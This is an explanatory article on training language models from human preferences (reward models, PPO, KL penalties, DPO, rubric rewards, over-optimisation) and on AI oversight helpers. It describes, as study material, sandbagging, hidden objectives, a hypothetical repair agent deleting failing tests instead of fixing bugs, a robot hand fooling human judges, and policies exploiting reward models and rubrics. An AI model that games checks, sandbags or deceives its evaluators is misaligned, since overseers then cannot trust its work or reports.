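# Training language models from human preferences, and whether oversight needs specialised helpers

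## What preference training and oversight are

Preference training is a method of improving a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People say which of two outputs is better, and developers adjust the model towards the outputs people choose. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Oversight means finding out what an AI model does, what it could do and why, so that people can correct it. The two overlap because anyone who compares two outputs is already checking a model's work, and people now use assistants made with preference training to help with the checking.

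### From predicting text to earning a score

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes such networks as layers of simple processing units, or neurons, whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. When the network gets an example wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the same error would be slightly smaller next time.

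In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token from enormous quantities of ordinary text. It is trained to put as much probability as possible on the token that actually follows the text so far. According to *RLP* (2025), which proposes adding rewards to pretraining, next-token prediction remains the dominant objective because it suits left-to-right writing and makes a network accurate on many other tasks.

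Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert (2025) gave one of Meta's base models, Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, the Gregorian calendar and an executive order on faith-based charities, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

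Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. People write demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response, and the model is trained to predict the next token in them. For a summariser, a demonstration is a long post with a summary written by a person. The model picks up the format quickly, but imitation has weaknesses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several before describing how a summariser was trained on people's choices instead. The training objective doesn't separate important errors from trivial ones. If a demonstration reads "he lost his job in March", a model that leans towards "May" can get the same penalty as one that leans towards "position" for "job", though only "May" gets a fact wrong. The objective also rewards the model for imitating careless demonstrations. Finally, the model always continues a person's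 text in training, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes it has made.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, not demonstrations. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. It earns one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it repeats the choices that led to points more often, until it reliably turns the heater on when the room is cold and leaves it off when the room is warm. The rule that picks an action in each situation is called the policy.

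The language model is the policy, and each complete response is an action. The score applies to the whole response, so nobody has to identify which words lowered it. The algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely, then samples new responses and repeats. Unlike a demonstration, which can only show the model one thing to do, a score can also mark things to avoid.

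A program can often check an answer in mathematics, but no instrument measures the quality of a summary. Preference training builds a measure from human judgements. People make preference comparisons, judging which of two outputs is better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score any output. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs that score higher. Because the reward model only approximates what people think, too much of this training causes over-optimisation: past some point, scores rise while people judge the outputs to be worse. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy drifts away from the model it started as.

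By late 2026, preference training was one part of a longer process. Lambert places it after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which improves performance in areas such as mathematics and coding.

### Why comparing is easier

A developer could use a formula to tell a model what a good summary is. The best known, ROUGE, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with the judgments of people they had hired to evaluate summaries. When both summaries in a pair came from models trained only to imitate demonstrations, ROUGE agreed with the judges about 57% of the time. When both came from the preference-trained model, whose summaries were better, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

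The instructions to those judges suggest why a better formula is hard to write. They list essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of weight, but include the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Judges were to learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback. People can evidently make them, at least roughly, without being able to write down how.

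The same thing happened with a task unrelated to language. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped much less gracefully.

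The other option is to demonstrate the task, which takes someone who can do it well. For a backflip, that person would have to steer the robot's joints through the air. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the backflip, aimed at tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily produce it. For summaries the gap is smaller, since most literate people can write one. Writing a good summary is still harder than comparing two, because the writer has to decide what matters in a post and fit it into two sentences, while the person comparing only has to read both against the post and notice which one misses the point.

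*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned this intuition into an explicit assumption that, for many tasks we care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. The assumption matters because, if it holds, people can train models to do things they could not do themselves, whereas a model that copies its teachers will not usually end up far ahead of them. One exception the paper names is a task whose output is a bare yes or no, since checking the answer takes as much work as answering the question. Asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to write.

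Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains, and that the comparisons were just as useful for training. Comparisons also work where no correct answer exists. Lambert, for example, printed two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, and readers can prefer one without believing that either is right. But a comparison only shows which of two answers the judge preferred, so if two summaries both get a name wrong, the preferred one will still contain that error.

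A comparison is also unreliable if the judge can't see clearly what happened. In another of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move in front of the object, which from the camera's angle looked like a successful grasp, and the people watching approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

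### What oversight involves

In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a 2025 talk on the work of Transluce, which builds oversight tools, Schwettmann said that "oversight" has classically meant one of two things. Developers check whether training makes a system match human judgements, or whether the system does its tasks accurately. The word now often covers much more. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* lists questions an overseer would like to ask: in which situations the model sandbags (does worse than it could), whether it has an objective it would deny if asked, and whether it treats users differently once it has inferred who they are. Comparing pairs of answers cannot settle these questions.

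One example can introduce most of the terms. Suppose a company has an AI agent that repairs software overnight, and its engineers worry that the agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

The subject model is the model under oversight, here the one that drives the repair agent. A transcript is the full text record of a conversation or task run. For the repair agent, it contains one night's instructions, commands, program output and replies, and may run to hundreds of pages. A helper is an AI model that helps people oversee the subject model, for instance by searching the transcript for deleted tests. An engineer who pastes the transcript into an ordinary chatbot and asks about deleted tests is using a general-purpose helper. A model that the company trained on thousands of transcripts in which people had marked every deleted test would be a specialised helper.

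A judge model is a language model that decides whether an output meets a written criterion, or rubric, such as "the agent removed a test without saying so". Unlike a reward model, it applies a standard that someone has written down. Transluce sketches how a judge model could help test for sandbagging. The overseer takes 20 tasks and runs the subject model on each one twice, once with a line at the top announcing a safety evaluation and once without. A judge model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the announcement, the check counts those tasks as a case of sandbagging.

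All of this works on text. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. When the repair agent processes the word "test" in an instruction, for example, each of its layers produces a list of them. The larger of the two main summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues trained, small by present standards, had 32 layers, each passing on 4,096 numbers for every token. That makes 131,072 numbers per token, and about 67 million for the longest input it accepted, 512 tokens. Activations may hold information that never reaches the output, but a person looking at them sees only unlabelled decimals.

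A helper's recall is the share of real cases that it finds, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. Suppose the company has 10,000 transcripts and the agent improperly deleted a test in 20 of them. If a helper flags 50 transcripts and 15 of those contain an improper deletion, its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

It is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. A helper that flags every transcript has perfect recall but only 0.2% precision, while one that flags only the most blatant deletion has perfect precision but only 5% recall. High precision is especially hard to reach because deletions are rare. If a helper catches all 20 deletions and wrongly flags just 1% of the 9,980 harmless transcripts, it raises about 100 false alarms, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because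 a helper that never flags anything is right about 99.8% of the transcripts.

### What might an overseer lack?

General-purpose assistants already summarise well enough that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the ordinary things they do. An overseer with 10,000 transcripts could give them to an assistant and ask what happened. What could an overseer need that ordinary assistants lack?

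The two main oversight tasks that might need a specialised helper are finding rare events and interpreting activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Rare events are hard to find because a summary gives only the gist of a record, while the overseer may be looking for something that happened once in several thousand runs, perhaps with only a vague description of it. Activations are a different problem because ordinary assistants learned from text that people can read, and it is unclear how much special training a model needs before it can accurately describe another model's activations in words. General-purpose assistants might manage both tasks with suitable tools and another year of improvement.

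## How a summariser is trained from human comparisons

The summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2020 is still the clearest worked example of preference training. Developers have since replaced several parts of the training method, but most current methods are easiest to understand as changes to it.

### A first attempt that taught copying

OpenAI had tried the idea a year earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Hired labellers read a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best. While the policy was training, the researchers collected these choices and retrained the reward model 19 times.

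The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and the labellers slightly preferred an even cruder method, which took the first three sentences of the text. The labellers had instructions to penalise invented facts but none about copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copied sentences, which is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

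The researchers and the labellers judged quality differently. Given four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers picked the same one about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Guessing would give 25%. Because the reward model was trained on the labellers' choices, it learned the wrong idea of quality.

### Collecting better comparisons

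For the 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They removed duplicates, posts of more than 512 tokens and posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, which left 287,790. Supervised fine-tuning needed decent summaries to imitate, so for that stage they kept only the 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The narrow range limits the effect of length on the comparisons, since a longer summary can include more information. Reinforcement learning could use the larger set because it needs no example summaries. About two thirds of the filtered posts were about relationships.

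A model fine-tuned on these summaries wrote many of the first candidates. In each round, the researchers sent labellers a large batch of paired summaries, trained a reward model on every comparison so far, used it to produce better summaries, and added some of those to the next batch. The first reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons, and the full dataset grew to 64,832. The later rounds matter because a reward model trained only on early, clumsy summaries has little basis for choosing between two good ones.

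Working in batches also left time to check the labellers' work, which had been hard to do in 2019. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Before reading a post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. The labeller then read the post and marked which summary was better, and how confidently, on a nine-point scale. Labellers and researchers discussed hard cases in a chat room and on video calls. The researchers dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

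On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing between two summaries gives 50% agreement. But labellers now agreed with researchers at least as often as researchers agreed with each other.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from hard choices. In one post, a bride whose mother left when she was 14 dreads going dress shopping with her future mother-in-law. One summary included doubts she never expressed about whether to try on dresses at all. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, but left out nearly everything else. Four labellers chose the first and three the second.

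In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether discarding disputed comparisons improves a reward model. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each from the same dataset. The most accurate one learned from a mix of easy and disputed comparisons, in about the proportions of the original data. It beat the model trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement. The model trained only on the most disputed comparisons did much worse than the rest. Gooding and Mansoor argue that near-unanimous pairs tend to differ in obvious ways, so a reward model can learn only superficial lessons from them.

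### Turning choices into scores

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised summariser, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Given a post x and a summary y, it produces a score, r(x, y). The labellers' comparisons contain no such scores, so training has to work backwards from their choices. For each pair, the reward model scores both summaries, and the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability:

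P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen summary 1.5 and the rejected one 0.3, the gap of 1.2 gives a 77% predicted probability that the labeller prefers the chosen summary, and a loss of 0.26. If the labeller had picked the other summary, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 23% and the loss 1.46. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69 whichever summary the labeller picks.

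The difference between two summaries' scores therefore reflects the share of people who prefer each one, even though each labeller only picks the better summary. If 22 people split evenly over a pair, the average loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If 77% of them prefer one summary, the average loss is lowest when that summary scores 1.2 higher than the other.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two summaries' scores. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the summaries written by Reddit users averaged zero. The model predicts that people would prefer a summary scoring 2.0 to one scoring zero about 88% of the time.

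### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The policy also starts as a copy of the supervised summariser. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, 256 at a time for the larger model, and the reward model scores each finished summary. A separate network, called the value function, estimates the summary's final reward from the text so far. PPO raises the probability of the summary's tokens if the actual reward beats that estimate and lowers it if the reward falls short. It also limits how far a single batch can move those probabilities, because a big change based on a few hundred noisy scores can ruin the policy. Training ran for a million summaries, which took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model, or one graphics processor running for most of a year.

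The full reward subtracts the KL penalty from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy would write the whole summary y for post x, π_start(y|x) is the same probability for the supervised model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that model. With β at 0.05, the value used for the main models, a summary with a score of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 20 has a penalty of 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 and a net reward of 1.0. A summary with a lower score of 1.8 but a ratio of only 10 has a penalty of 0.5 and a higher net reward of 1.3.

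A log ratio of 20 means that the policy has become about 485 million times as likely to write that exact summary. A 40-token summary reaches that ratio if each token becomes about 1.65 times as likely on average. The average log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which gives the penalty its name. It was 18 for the smaller trained model and 14 for the larger.

One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model has seen, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out of a simpler test in which an automatic classifier rewarded cheerful story continuations. The policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", an extreme case of over-optimisation.

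The penalty also preserves variety. If training used the score alone, it would push the policy towards always writing whichever summary scores best. As the policy puts more probability on one summary, that summary's log ratio rises and so does the penalty, so training favours keeping some probability on alternatives. The policy therefore keeps trying different summaries and may find better ones.

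However, the penalty does not make the content good. During the 2019 work, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left intact the penalty that kept the output close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

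### Two ways to avoid reinforcement learning

A reward model can improve summaries without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the supervised model writes n summaries of the same post, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues used this method for some of the summaries in their later batches, with n as high as 512.

Best-of-n also stays close to the starting model. Picking the best of n samples can make a summary at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model, so its log ratio is at most log n. The average log ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for n = 64 and only 5.2 for n = 512. PPO moved the policy much further, but at the same average reward, labellers found the two methods' summaries about equally good. The drawback of best-of-n is that every request to a best-of-64 summariser requires writing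 64 summaries and discarding 63.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does train the policy, but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective that PPO pursues, which is the highest average score minus β times the KL divergence. Mathematicians already knew the form of the best possible policy for that objective. It takes the probability that the starting model gives each summary, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

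π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible summary of the post, which is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can be solved for the score instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward-model loss uses only the gap between two summaries of the same post. Z(x) depends on the post alone, so it is the same for both summaries and cancels. Putting the rest into the loss, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one, gives:

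loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / π_start(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_start(rejected|x)])

Every term is now a probability that a language model can compute directly. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen summary by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 8. The gap is 0.1 × (4 + 8) = 1.2, so the predicted preference is again 77% and the loss is 0.26. The policy also serves as a reward model, because the change in a summary's probability is its score.

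In practice, DPO is much like supervised fine-tuning on a fixed list of comparisons. Each step makes the chosen summary more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

They also tried DPO on the Reddit posts, with a model of about six billion weights. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. This is a modest lead in one experiment on a fairly small model, but DPO achieved it with a far simpler procedure and almost no tuning.

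### AI judges in place of people

GPT-4, the judge in that experiment, agreed with people 67% or 70% of the time on the direct comparison between DPO and PPO, depending on the prompt, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. When the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important information, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues used a version that also asked for conciseness.

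A language model that agrees this closely with human judges can supply training data as well as test results. The developer gives the model the post, two summaries and a written instruction about what to prefer, and records its choice as if a labeller had made it. The developer then trains the reward model and the policy exactly as before. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe early examples, including Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model generated comparisons about qualities such as harmlessness and people contributed little more than the written instructions.

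AI feedback makes comparisons cheap to collect, but it also passes on the AI judge's biases. If a judge with GPT-4's bias towards longer text labelled the whole dataset, the reward model would learn to score longer summaries higher, and the policy would learn to pad them. Stiennon and colleagues checked their labellers' judgements against those of researchers, and this check is just as necessary when the labeller is a machine.

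### What developers use now

The recipes that developers published in 2026 still contain most of these parts, but rely less on preference comparisons. The main addition is an automatically checked reward, often called a verifiable reward. A program compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs its code against tests, and returns a score. *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, describes this as the dominant way to train reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that such checks cost almost nothing and always return the same score for the same answer, whereas a policy can find and exploit a reward model's mistakes. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

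*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows how the algorithm has changed as well. In its reasoning stage, the model writes 32 responses to each problem, and judge models or other evaluation systems mark each one as a pass or a fail. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so it needs no value function. If 8 of the 32 responses pass, each pass counts as about +1.7 and each failure as about −0.6. The developers also dropped the KL penalty from this stage to speed up improvement. Policy drift may do less harm here, because a pass-or-fail check on a mathematical answer is probably harder to exploit than a learned score for style.

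For work that no program can check, many developers now use rubrics. A judge model grades the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the grades. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has the judge give 0 to 4 points per criterion, converts these to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes an average weighted by importance. A rubric for the bride's post might give a weight of 3 to mentioning her dread of dress shopping, 2 to making no false claims and 1 to brevity. A summary with 4, 2 and 4 points would then earn (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/6, or about 0.83. Unlike a single score from a reward model, the separate grades show where the summary lost marks. The method also requires many judgements, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it depends heavily on the quality of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds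 that a rubric is only a proxy for quality, because training rewards the policy for passing the rubric as the judge applies it.

Developers disagree about whether to keep using the older kind of reward model, which outputs a score. In the stage that shapes general conversation, *GLM-5* combines rewards from these models with rewards from fixed rules and from judge models that write an evaluation. It reports that the reward models' scores are steadier than the judges' evaluations but easier for the policy to exploit. It also includes responses written by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic.

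*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from another Chinese developer, reports dropping score-only reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy judges responses itself, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The developers say this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe from September, still uses reinforcement learning against a reward model for open-ended quality, but its developers used an existing public reward model and collected no new human labels. They preferred this to DPO because the reward model scores the policy's current responses, while DPO learns from a fixed set of older ones.

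DPO is still used, often alongside reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes a model, lists the training stages of several openly documented models. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checked rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO. *Thomson* (2026) applies DPO to an agent that researches questions and writes reports. It splits completed runs into decision points and pairs a better next step with a worse one, such as searching for a source instead of answering straight away. This prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

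Comparisons can also train models to judge responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of data as the 2020 experiment: a prompt, two responses and a record of which was preferred. One model writes a rubric for the prompt, and another uses it to choose between the responses. Both receive a reward when the choice matches the recorded preference.

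## How well preference-trained summarisers perform

Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarisers with the same kind of comparison they had used for training. Labellers saw a Reddit post with two summaries, one by a model and one by the person who wrote the post, and chose the better summary. A model whose summaries were only as good as the writers' would win half the time.

The smaller preference-trained model, with 1.3 billion weights, won 61% of these comparisons. A supervised model ten times its size, which had only learned to imitate the writers' summaries, won 43%. The larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion weights, won about 70%.

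Part of that lead came from length, because the preference-trained models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the labellers' choices from which two summarisers were being compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then used it to estimate how often each summariser would win if the summaries were equally long. The larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

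Labellers also rated individual summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger preference-trained model got a 7 overall for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the writers' own summaries. It beat the supervised model on all four scales, with the largest margin on coverage.

In one post, someone with two jobs forgot to tell one boss about her hours at the other, so the boss left her off that week's schedule. The supervised model wrote that she was scheduled for the wrong week, and labellers gave its summary 5 for accuracy and 3 overall. The preference-trained model got the facts right and scored 5 overall. A base model of the same size wrote only "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." Labellers gave this 7 for accuracy, since it is true, but 3 for coverage and 2 overall.

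These results have two limits. The ratings show that Reddit users' own summaries are a fairly low bar. Also, the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, while the supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. The researchers could not afford to have labellers spend as long writing excellent demonstrations, so the experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time.

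### From Reddit posts to news articles

The researchers then had the Reddit-trained models summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The reference summaries were the highlights that the news sites had published with the articles.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
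| 6.7B preference-trained model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| News sites' highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The preference-trained model almost matched the highlights, but this is weak evidence of its quality because the highlights were poor summaries. Labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to the highlights. In 20 of 143 cases, they rated those sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because the news site expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that was not in the article.

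The gap between the two Reddit-trained models is better evidence. Both had seen only Reddit posts in their summarisation training, and the preference-trained one scored 0.84 points higher on news. Its summaries were 48 characters longer on average. Among its own summaries, each extra 100 characters went with 0.87 more points, so length would explain at most about half of the gap. The rest suggests that preference training taught the model something about summaries in general. Unlike the 2019 model, it did not rely on copying, and its Reddit summaries shared slightly less wording with the posts than the supervised model's did.

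### What the reward model learned

The larger reward model predicted labellers' choices about as well as another labeller could. On pairs of Reddit summaries from the larger supervised model, it agreed with labellers 70% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time. On news summaries, the figures were 66.5% and 66.9%. The news result is less impressive because always picking the longer summary would have agreed with labellers 62% of the time, compared with 57% on the Reddit pairs.

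Stiennon and colleagues also built pairs of summaries in which they knew which one should score higher. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. They also asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 84% of the time, and a separate group of labellers preferred it 86% of the time.

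But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit made the summary longer, the model favoured the edited version 89% of the time, the same rate as people. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model favoured the edited version only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

Other tests revealed stranger weaknesses. The larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58% of cases. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the summary with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger model did so about a quarter of the time. The smaller model had probably learned to reward such questions everywhere, because most of the training posts came from relationship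 forums, where the question is often the point of the post.

Reward models became more accurate with more data and larger sizes, but the gains were gradual. The researchers trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion weights, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so eight times as many comparisons would add just over three points. Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 points.

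### Why ROUGE does worse

ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. The usual score combines the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the summary with the fraction of the summary's words that appear in the reference.

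Suppose the reference summary is "my landlord won't fix the broken fridge". The summary "my landlord won't fix the broken heater" names the wrong appliance, but it matches six of the seven words and so has a ROUGE-1 score of 6/7, or 0.86. "The owner of my flat refuses to repair the refrigerator" is correct, but it scores only 0.24 because the only words it shares with the reference are "my" and "the". Its ROUGE-2 score is zero because it shares no pair of consecutive words with the reference.

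ROUGE is an especially poor target for optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, which generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, to optimise for ROUGE and for their reward models, with n up to 2,048. As n grew, summary quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on differing mixes of easy and disputed comparisons, then measured how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For relevance, meaning the selection of important content, the reward model that predicted people's choices most accurately reached 0.74, and ROUGE-1 only 0.41. For factual consistency with the article, the same reward model reached only 0.35, against 0.53 for ROUGE-1, while a reward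 model trained on the least disputed comparisons reached 0.75. A reward model can therefore predict people's overall choices well and still measure factual consistency poorly.

### When higher scores mean worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how soon over-optimisation sets in by training several policies against an earlier version of their smaller reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.10 to 0.05 let the policy drift much further from the supervised model, raising the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit writers' own.

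Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted more gains, but labellers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. A 28-year-old man in San Jose had posted about wanting to learn gymnastics, and the summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and went on to describe negative effects on his fitness, "both personally and academically". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a shared password followed almost the same template, with the same misspellings, and most ended with a plea for help such as "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. The pleas resemble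 the "What should I do?" that the smaller reward model had scored too highly, though the researchers did not trace the cause.

### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion weights and defined its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

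The gold score rose and then fell, along curves that simple formulas fit well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and have to be fitted to data. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises and b how fast the gain wears off. In the formula for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 samples. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

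Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models led to higher peak gold scores. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

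Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than those trained without it. The penalty only kept the policy from going so far, much as stopping the training early would. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, and both follow a bell curve. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, and the other point is noise. Choosing higher-scoring responses would still improve quality, but on average by only half as much as the score rises. For quality to fall, the errors have to grow in the direction that training pushes the policy. The gymnastics summary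 shows how this can happen, because it was so unlike anything in the comparisons that the reward model had no basis for judging it.

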